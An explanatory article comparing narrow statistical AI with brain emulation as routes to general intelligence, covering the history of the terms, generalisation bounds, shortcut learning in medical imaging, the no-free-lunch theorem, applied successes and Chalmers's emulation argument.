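# Narrow statistical AI and the brain-emulation view of general intelligence

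## What narrow AI, general intelligence and brain emulation mean

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is a computer system that does well in one or a few domains but needs rebuilding or retraining to work in another. A domain is a bounded class of tasks and the kind of data that describes them, such as chess positions or chest X-rays. Many narrow systems are statistical, meaning that engineers fit them to many examples from a domain so they can make predictions about new cases of the same sort. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Definitions differ on how many domains the system must handle and how well it must do in them.

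People have long disagreed about how to build such a general system. The human brain is the only known general intelligence, so one side holds that the way to build another is to copy it. A brain emulation, in the strict sense, is software that copies a particular brain's working parts and connections closely enough to reproduce what that brain does. Its makers would need a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, and a good deal of knowledge about how each neuron behaves. Brain-inspired AI is a looser category of systems that borrow a principle or a structure from the brain without copying any particular brain.

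### Neural networks, training and language models

Most current AI systems, narrow or not, are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function built out of many small ones, called units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by weights w₁ to wₙ, adds the results to a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple curve f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A common choice of f turns every negative sum into zero. Engineers arrange the units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For example, a network can take the brightness of each pixel in a scan as input and output a number that doctors can read as the probability of a tumour. The name reflects a rough analogy with nerve cells, which also combine many incoming signals, but a unit leaves out most of the biology of a neuron, including its chemistry, its shape and the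 timing of its pulses.

Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the network's output is worthless at first. To train a tumour detector, engineers collect scans that doctors have already labelled. The training program runs a scan through the network and computes how far the output is from the doctors' label. It then uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats these steps many times with more scans. This is a form of statistical learning, which means fitting a model to examples so that it predicts well on new cases from the same source. Engineers test the result on scans they held back, because a network can score well on its training examples simply by memorising them. Success on cases outside the training set is called generalisation. Scans from another hospital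 with a different make of scanner are a harder test than held-back scans from the same hospital. Such a difference between the training data and the data a system meets in use is called distribution shift.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on a large part of what people have put online. To produce text, the model chooses a fragment using these probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Developers usually follow this with further training that rewards the model for following instructions and solving problems. *AI labs are claiming “AGI”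 is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks next-word prediction is unlike other specialised tasks, such as chess, because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

### From general aims to bounded problems

The founders of AI had broad aims. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) asked for money to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They set out to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. The Oxford English Dictionary treats their proposal as the first use of the phrase "artificial intelligence", according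 to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*.

Some of the systems that followed were meant to be general but were much less so in practice. The early General Problem Solver took a goal and broke it into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle them. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi, and puzzles in which each letter of a sum stands for a digit. Pennachin and Goertzel object in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that these are not really general problems, and that the program did no learning. They also review Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s as an attempt to create true AI by writing all of common sense down in formal logic. The encoding turned out to be an enormous job, and on their account it produced a useful database and a specialised engine for drawing inferences from it. Neither project was statistical,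 so narrowness is not just a side effect of learning from data.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007) recounts that mainstream researchers turned to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) says the field "largely settled for" narrow systems and gives two famous examples from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but its makers could not have applied it to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, but to use its technology for insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and get people to score the relevant data. The paper compares this to performing brain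 surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Both machines were superb at what they did, but they were narrow because adapting them to other tasks took so much work.

Pennachin and Goertzel only partly accept the assumption, held by most of the field, that solutions to bounded problems would add up to general intelligence. They argue that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system, so years of work on the parts may be less progress toward a whole mind than it seems.

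### How the terms took hold

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did much to spread the phrase "narrow AI". In a 2005 book he used it for AI that performs "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence", at human level or better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote the passage and note that a narrow system can therefore outperform people at its task, though its range is limited. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become gradually less narrow as engineers combined methods into more complex systems. He used "strong" as the opposite of "narrow".

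"AGI" came out of a search for a book title. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful AI with broad abilities, under the provisional title *Real AI*, which Goertzel knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he "didn't love it tremendously" but found it better than the alternatives. He disliked Kurzweil's "strong AI" for two reasons. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", an odd label for a chess player like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else. The new phrase also echoed the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. (The collection is usually dated 2007, though Goertzel gives 2005 and Wang 2006.)

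Goertzel later learned that Gubrud had already used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. In this first known use, the term refers to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud adds that such systems may be modeled on the brain but need not be, and that they need not be conscious.

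In their opening chapter Pennachin and Goertzel set AGI against narrow AI, and they draw on psychologists' theories of intelligence to name five abilities that an artificial system should have if it is roughly to match the general intelligence of humans:

1. It can solve general problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense in which a human can.
2. Most probably, it can also solve problems in particular domains and contexts with particular efficiency.
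3. It can use its general and its specialised abilities together, in a unified way.
4. It can learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers.
5. It gets better at novel types of problem as it gains experience with them.

The second item may seem surprising in a definition of generality, but Pennachin and Goertzel include it because human intelligence "is not all that general". Most people estimate abstract probabilities badly, for instance, but do much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Pennachin and Goertzel guess that any general system with similarly limited resources will also have specialities, though they admit that the list may lean too heavily on the human case. The last two items require more than wide knowledge, because the system must keep learning after its makers release it. This ability is close to what researchers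 now call continual learning, which means gaining lasting new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones.

None of the five mentions neurons. Pennachin and Goertzel hold that intelligence depends on what a system does, whatever goes on inside it. But they grant that certain internal structures may turn out to be necessary in any sufficiently intelligent system, and they thought psychology and AI were nowhere near able to settle the question. Much of the case for copying the brain depends on whether such structures are necessary.

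### Searle's weak and strong AI

Goertzel wanted to avoid the philosophical use of "strong AI", which comes from John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle distinguishes two claims about computers and the mind. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating and testing hypotheses. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. People often use "weak AI" as a synonym for "narrow AI", but Searle's term refers to a claim about what computers are useful for, not to a kind of machine.

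Searle rejects strong AI with a thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he gives answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either. He also considers the objection that the program might simulate the actual firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, he replaces the symbols with water pipes. Each pipe junction stands for a synapse (a connection between two neurons), a man opens and closes valves according to the rules, and the right answers come out at the far end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation reproduces the pattern of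 the firings but not the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

Whether or not that argument works, it is about understanding rather than breadth of ability. Searle grants for the sake of argument that the answers are perfect. If a machine could do every job a person can do, it would count as AGI on most definitions, but Searle would still deny that it understood anything. He would deny it of a brain emulation running on an ordinary computer for the same reason. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts people as machines, and that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like a human one could think too.

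### Three questions inside one contrast

The terms "narrow statistical AI" and "a general intelligence copied from the brain" combine answers to three separate questions, so they are not two ends of one scale.

One difference between AI systems is how broad their competence is. Breadth is independent of level of skill. Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Breadth is also hard to measure exactly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are very many possible goals and environments, and that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weight them into a single score. They still accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrow compared with people on almost any plausible measure, and that rough comparison is enough here.

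AI systems also differ in how they acquire their competence. Programmers can write it in by hand, as Cyc's did, or the system can learn it from examples. Pennachin and Goertzel suggest that this difference may matter more than the long-running argument over whether AI should be built on logic.

Finally, designs differ in how closely they imitate human intelligence, and Pennachin and Goertzel describe a range from the closest imitation to the loosest. Programmers could copy the brain atom by atom, create virtual neurons and synapses, reproduce the brain's overall architecture without its details, or follow psychologists' accounts of the mind and ignore the brain. Some designers borrow almost nothing from what science knows about human intelligence. Only a detailed copy of a particular brain, at the level of its cells or atoms, counts as emulation.

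Five systems, four of them real, show how freely the answers combine.

| System | How broad is its competence? | How did it acquire that competence? | Where did the design come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded chess program | Narrow: chess | Programmers wrote it in | Engineers |
| Tumour detector | Narrow: one kind of scan | Learned from labelled scans | Engineers, with a loose debt to neurons |
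| Large language model | Broad: most things people do with text, and more | Learned from text, then from further training | Engineers, with the same loose debt |
| Simulated fruit-fly brain | Narrow: a few fly behaviours | Evolution shaped it; researchers copied it | A fly's connectome |
| Emulation of a human brain (imagined) | Broad: whatever the original person could do | Evolution and one person's life shaped it; researchers would copy it | A particular human brain |

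The chess program and the tumour detector are equally narrow, though only the detector learned its task. The language model also came out of statistical learning but is far broader than the detector, so a statistical system need not be narrow. Copying a brain does not guarantee general intelligence either. Researchers have simulated the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and a more accurate copy would reproduce the fly's limits more exactly. Cyc's founders aimed for a system that was both broad and written by hand, which nobody has achieved.

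Learning and copying also overlap. Much of an adult human brain's competence comes from learning, so an emulation would start with the results of decades of learning, and a faithful one would keep learning.

These points clarify what the words mean, but settling the dispute itself requires evidence. Someone can accept every entry in the table and still argue that learning from data will fall short of human generality, or that only a copy of a human brain is sure to reach it.

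### How the meaning of AGI has drifted

The researchers who adopted the term AGI meant intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to "broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas", as Wang and Goertzel put it in their introduction to a later collection. Their definition doesn't use humans as a benchmark, unlike Google DeepMind's, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote as typical and which describes AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Wang finds that people interpret the "G" in several ways, including the ability to solve every problem that humans can solve or every problem that a computer could in principle solve. He complains that many people now treat "AGI" and "LLM" as the same thing. Musser describes a further change in meaning, with generality now implying superhuman ability and, for some speakers, consciousness. Because the term has so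 many meanings, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig could announce in 2023 that AGI was already here, and OpenAI could suggest in September 2026 that it had arrived or was about to, while Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, could insist on a system that learns better than people do from far less reading. Wang concludes that, without an agreed way to measure AGI, any statement that it has been achieved is only a personal opinion.

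## The case for systems trained for one domain

The first argument for narrow systems is that people can define the task exactly, measure the error and work to reduce it. There is no agreed way to measure AGI, but a tumour detector can be scored by running it on a thousand scans that doctors have already diagnosed and counting its mistakes. Such a score holds only for data from the same source as the test data.

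### What a test score guarantees

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes learning from data as selection. Engineers begin with a set of candidate models, and training picks one that does well on the examples. The danger is that the model did well by luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. A large group probably contains some good archers, but it contains more poor ones, and one of those may hit the bull's-eye by accident and get the place.

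To quantify the danger, let P be the probability distribution that generates the data, which are pairs (x, y) of an input x, such as a scan, and its correct label y. The expected error R_P(h) of a model h is the probability that h gives the wrong label for a new pair drawn from P. The sample error r(h) is the share of the n available examples that h gets wrong. Engineers care about the expected error but can compute only the sample error, so they need to know how much the two can differ.

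Take a single model, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and n independent examples from P. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two errors differ by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). With a whole set H of candidates, luck gets |H| chances, where |H| is the number of models in the set. The probability that at least one of them has so large a gap is therefore at most |H| times as great. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in an equivalent form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

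|R_P(h) − r(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

Suppose there are a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The two logarithms are about 13.8 and 3.7, which add up to 17.5. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0296. So, with 95% confidence, every model's sample error is within about 3 percentage points of its expected error. If the model that training picks is wrong on 4% of the sample, it should be wrong on no more than about 7% of new cases from P. Adding candidates widens this margin slowly, because only the logarithm of their number enters the formula. A trillion candidates would widen it to about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

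Modern neural networks are too big for this formula to be useful. The pneumonia detector tested in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) has 6,963,081 adjustable parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, ln|H| is about 154 million, and even with 100,000 examples the bound on the gap is about 2,800 percentage points. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so this bound guarantees nothing. Theorists have sharper tools that measure the richness of a set of models instead of counting its members, but in practice engineers rely on held-out examples. The model is fixed before it is tested on them, so |H| = 1, and 10,000 of them are enough to estimate its expected error to within 1.4 percentage points.

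Either way, the guarantee covers P and nothing else. The derivation assumes at the first step that the examples come independently from P, and no other source appears in it anywhere. More examples from P tighten the estimate for P, but they give no guarantee about a hospital with different patients. (An LLM's training text is so broad a source that LLMs may partly escape this limit.)

### When the source changes

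Some guarantee is still possible if the new source is similar enough to the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider cases such as a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then has to work for a new user. Call the training source A and the new one B. Apart from a term for sampling error, their main bound is

R_B(h) ≤ R_A(h) + D + λ

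for every model h in H. D measures how different the inputs from A and B look to the models in H. Take any two of the models and find how often they disagree with each other on inputs from A, then on inputs from B. D is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair produces. λ is the lowest total error, on A plus on B, that any single model in H achieves.

Engineers can estimate D without any labels from B by training a classifier to tell inputs from A apart from inputs from B. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two sources are. They can't estimate λ this way, because it depends on the correct labels at B. If λ is large, no model in the set does well on both A and B, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on A alone can't be expected to find a model that does well on B.

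An invented example shows how a model trained at hospital A can fail at hospital B even though a better model was available. One scanner at hospital A leaves a small mark on its images, and because doctors send the sickest patients to that scanner, the mark predicts disease correctly 95% of the time. At hospital B the mark is right only 50% of the time. The true sign of the disease, a faint shadow, is right 80% of the time at both hospitals. Training at hospital A favors the mark because it gives a 5% error rate, compared with 20% for the shadow. The model then passes every test on held-back scans from hospital A but is wrong half the time at hospital B. More data from hospital A would only make training more likely to favor the mark. Letting the model use both cues wouldn't help either if their errors are independent, because the mark is right in 83% of the cases at hospital A where the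 two disagree, so the model would learn to follow it.

The bound can also be loose. The mark and the shadow disagree on 23% of scans at A and 50% at B, so D is 27 points. The shadow is the best single rule for the two hospitals together, with 20% error at each, so λ is 40 points. Adding the mark's 5% error at A gives an upper bound of 72% on its error at B, which is actually 50%. A guarantee of at most 72% error is useless to a hospital, so in practice someone has to test the model at B.

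### Shortcuts in real hospitals

Researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of the known problems of deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks) are symptoms of it. The paper also cites related findings in animal psychology and education, which suggest that biological learners may take shortcuts too.

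Zech and colleagues looked for shortcuts in models that detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images, and one on both, then tested each on new images from its own source and from elsewhere. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

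| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other large hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | not applicable | 0.815 |

Three of the five outside scores were significantly lower than the score at home. The two exceptions were the single-hospital models in Indiana, where the estimates are rough because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia.

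The joint model that Zech and colleagues trained scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when each hospital was scored separately. The pooled test was easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a model could do well just by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score. A rule that looked only at which hospital an image came from reached 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital from the image alone, and was right for more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, though most other regions of the image would have been enough by themselves.

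To test whether the pneumonia model used the shortcut, Zech and colleagues put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia was divided between the two. When the rate was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the shortcut raised the model's score in testing and lowered it in Indiana, though it leaves open what else varied between the real hospitals. At Mount Sinai, for example, an X-ray was labeled positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

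### The no-free-lunch theorem

A system trained for one domain has built-in assumptions that suit the domain. The no-free-lunch theorem does not prove that only such systems can work, though people sometimes cite it as proof. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a simple version with finitely many possible inputs, each with one of two labels. A learning algorithm is given the labels of some inputs but not all, and its errors are counted only on the rest. Every learning algorithm's expected error, averaged over all possible labellings of the inputs with equal weight, is exactly ½, the same as guessing.

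Their example is a bowl of oatmeal, which may be hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, making eight kinds of bowl. Someone who has tasted six of them wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty, which leaves four possibilities. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it gets both bowls right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average error is one half. An algorithm that bets against every pattern in the first six bowls does as well as one that follows the patterns.

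This argument depends on treating every labelling as equally likely, which means the six bowls carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote earlier critics who described this as a universe "in which learning is impossible". Past X-rays and storms plainly do carry information about new ones, so the theorem does not imply that all algorithms do equally well on them.

David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems in the 1990s, also denies that they justify the equal weighting. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he values them for showing that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems it actually meets. But he adds that knowing real problems are not all equally likely isn't enough to determine which algorithm suits them. Even choosing the model that does best on held-back data, as is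 common practice, has no formal justification without some assumption about the world, though he grants that no scientist would prefer to choose the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs a reason for assuming any distribution over problems at all. They defend a weaker claim that needs no such assumption. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

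The theorem is also compatible with the error bound, which guarantees only that a model's sample error is close to its expected error. Both can be high. A low error requires a good model among the candidates, and data alone can't ensure that there is one. This supports the case for narrow AI, because engineers who know a lot about X-rays can choose a small set of candidates that probably contains a good one, which can both lower the error and tighten the bound.

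The theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence. The problems people face are a tiny fraction of all conceivable labellings, and one set of assumptions might suit most of those problems. The breadth of human ability suggests that such a set exists. The theorem also doesn't favour copying the brain over other approaches, because a brain emulation would itself be an algorithm and would learn badly in some situations.

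### What systems trained for one domain have achieved

Board games were the most dramatic early success. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules and became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) through self-play alone.

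*The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) argues that both programs come close to learning from labelled examples, even though neither had a teacher to mark its moves. In Rothschild's view, many of the great successes of recent AI came from turning a very different problem into one with graded, corrective feedback. AlphaZero made its own labels. It searched ahead from each position, and training then adjusted the network to prefer the moves the search had favoured and to predict who would win the game. Games are ideal for this because the rules never change and the program can produce as many examples as it needs.

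DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so skill in one game did not transfer to another. The chess network could not even represent a move in Go. A strong human chess player who takes up shogi, by contrast, at least keeps the habit of thinking ahead about an opponent's threats. AlphaZero was a general method for making narrow systems, and each new game required a new round of training.

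Medicine has no perfect simulator, so the evidence there has to come from patients. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so sparing them a second reading is valuable in itself.

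Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups 98.5% of the women without cancer correctly got the all-clear, so the extra detections did not bring a higher rate of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI makes them at most 20% more common, and the upper end of the confidence interval is within that limit. A radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group, so the result is a success for radiologists using a narrow tool and provides little evidence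 about the tool alone. The trial is also a much better test than a score on stored images, because it measured what happened to women in ordinary screening.

Hurricane forecasting is the clearest current case of a narrow system doing better than human experts. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 past storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain that used to take about a decade. One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so forecasters can look at a thousand possible futures for each storm. The model uses a much coarser map of the atmosphere than traditional hurricane models do, and Google DeepMind admits that nobody fully understands how it makes such accurate forecasts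 from that map.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has also done well in live use. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models initially predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that for the season up to September 6, the model's track errors at five days were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, and it roughly matched them on storm strength.

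The comparison is slightly unfair to the human forecasters, who deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six hours, as this one's did at first with Hurricane Lowell, which makes it hard to plan an evacuation. But the Center has also drawn on the model for its own forecasts since 2025, which helps the human forecasters in the comparison and makes the model's lead on storm paths more impressive.

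### Brittleness and its remedies

The usual objection to these systems is that they are brittle, working well until something in their surroundings changes and then failing without warning. The change can occur within a single hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.76. On a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ended eleven months later, it scored 0.67. The paper considers several explanations, including an unlucky choice of training examples. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-room X-rays from those taken on its wards every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so a model trained for only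 one hospital can still learn a shortcut.

One reply from defenders of narrow systems is to train on wider data. In the invented example, suppose engineers add scans from hospital B to the training set. The mark's error on the mixture rises with B's share, from 5% with no scans from B to 50% with only scans from B. Once more than a third of the scans come from B, the mark's error exceeds the shadow's steady 20%, so the model learns to rely on the shadow and works at both hospitals. If labelled scans from B are scarce, engineers can give each one more weight. Ben-David and colleagues work out how much, given how different the sources are and how much data each provides. When they tried this on a real task, classifying texts as positive or negative, a suitable weighting did better than using either source alone or weighting every example equally.

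Training on data from more sources can also introduce shortcuts. Zech and colleagues' joint model had the best score in Indiana, but pooling data from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia let it use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. Adding sources helps when engineers check whether the source itself predicts the answer.

Developers who already know what shortcut a model uses can retrain it to ignore that shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek and Erion, 2020) did this for the direction from which an X-ray was taken, which can hint at how sick the patient is. The retrained model's predictions did not depend on the direction, and it did better than a standard model on images from an outside hospital. Sometimes developers can correct a model's output without retraining it. The European weather centre's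 AI model badly underestimated the strength of hurricanes, and *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a small added step that adjusts its output. Lowry reports that this step cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season, though so far it works only for single forecasts, not the large sets of forecasts that professionals prefer.

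Retraining and patching depend on somebody noticing the problem, so the system also has to be monitored in use. Ben-David and colleagues' method for estimating D could provide a warning that takes little effort. If a classifier can easily tell this month's scans from the training scans, the inputs have changed and the old test score is in doubt. This method won't detect a change in what the inputs mean, such as when a mark stays just as common but is no longer associated with disease. To detect that, people have to compare predictions with outcomes. Hurricane forecasters can do this within days, but breast screening programs have to wait about two years for missed cancers to show up.

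Some failures would get past all of these checks. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A model that learned to look for tubes could score well at every hospital that tested it, with no sign of distribution shift, and then miss untreated patients in the emergency room. The fault is in the examples people chose to define the task, and spotting it takes someone who knows what the model is for.

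The replies are good enough for a valuable, fairly stable task where people have the resources to keep checking and retraining the system. A fixed task also makes a system easier to test for safety. But all the replies rely on people to notice the change and rebuild the system, and that reliance is what makes it narrow. They don't help with an unforeseen problem for which nobody has collected data.

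## The case for the human brain as the model of general intelligence

People can cope with problems on which nobody has collected data. A doctor who meets a new disease has no labelled cases, but she can reason from what she knows about other diseases, try a treatment and learn from the result. General intelligence is therefore possible, at least to the degree that humans have it. Pennachin and Goertzel base the simplest argument for copying the brain on this fact. A human being is a particular configuration of atoms, so if engineers could analyse the configuration of a brain and reproduce it exactly in a digital simulation, they would almost certainly get a general intelligence. Doing this is an engineering problem, though a very hard one.

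Copying the human brain is attractive because it requires little understanding of how intelligence works. Someone who designs a general system from scratch relies on a theory of what intelligence needs, and the system will fall short if the theory leaves something out. A copy of the whole brain contains every part, so its maker doesn't have to know which ones matter.

Human intelligence shows that an exact enough copy of the brain would be generally intelligent, but it gives no reason to think that general intelligence requires such a copy. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. The argument also leaves open how exact the copy must be, which is the subject of much of the dispute.

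### How much of the brain to copy

Pennachin and Goertzel distinguish degrees of imitation, from copying the brain's atoms to copying the mind as psychologists study it. Each step away from the atoms requires less measurement and computing power, but the builders need a better theory of what they are leaving out.

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water, so it contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms. Storing one byte about each atom would take a hundred trillion terabytes, even before simulating any movement. The existence argument is strongest for an atomic copy because it would leave almost nothing out, but no scanner can record a brain in anything like this detail. In 2007 Pennachin and Goertzel considered the idea little more than speculation. Based on Kurzweil's curves of improving scanners and computers, they found it plausible that people could try it around 2030 to 2050,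 but they warned that such projections are very risky.

Simulating neurons and synapses takes far less computation than simulating atoms. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so one simulated neuron replaces more than a thousand trillion atoms. But the builders need a correct account of what a neuron does, and any mistake in it is repeated in all 86 billion copies. In a common simplified model, a neuron adds up all its inputs and fires when the total passes a single threshold. Some experiments suggest that a neuron has several sites, each with its own threshold, and that each site adds up only the signals arriving from its own direction. If that is right, a simulation built from the simplified neurons would reproduce the brain's wiring but not how its neurons work.

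Builders who copy only the brain's overall architecture keep its division of labour and fill in the parts with whatever mechanisms work. In the visual cortex, for instance, one stream of processing learns to recognise objects and another learns to locate them, and engineers could reproduce that split without simulating real neurons. These builders no longer need to scan a brain, but they lose most of the support of the existence argument. Brains prove that neurons arranged in a certain way can produce general intelligence, but there is no known example of the same arrangement producing it with different parts.

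Copying the mind as psychologists describe it would take the least work but carry the greatest risk of error. One contributor to Pennachin and Goertzel's edited collection proposed that the essential human capability is dealing with changing three-dimensional scenes, and that our other abilities are largely offshoots of it. If this is right, engineers could build that capability first and add the rest around it, but if it is wrong, they would end up with only a good vision system. Pennachin and Goertzel add that even a correct theory of this kind would describe only one way of having a mind.

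Staying close to the brain also has disadvantages. Pennachin and Goertzel began their own general system with a design that drew substantially on the human brain, but found it increasingly sensible to depart from it because other methods ran more efficiently on the computers they had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another contributor to their book, warned that a system modelled too closely on the brain might be unable to use the advantages of being digital, such as inspecting and rewriting its own workings. Both are reasons to prefer a different design if one is available, but neither is evidence against the claim that a close copy would work.

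### The emulation argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns the existence argument into a short proof, which makes it easier to see what an opponent has to deny:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

In Chalmers's argument, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. An emulation simulates the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, which is a lower standard than strictly copying a particular person's brain. Chalmers uses "defeaters" for things that might prevent AI, namely disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of motivation, and active prevention such as a ban on the research. The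 difficulty of the task doesn't count as a defeater, because the conclusion that there will be AI unless defeaters prevent it would then be trivial.

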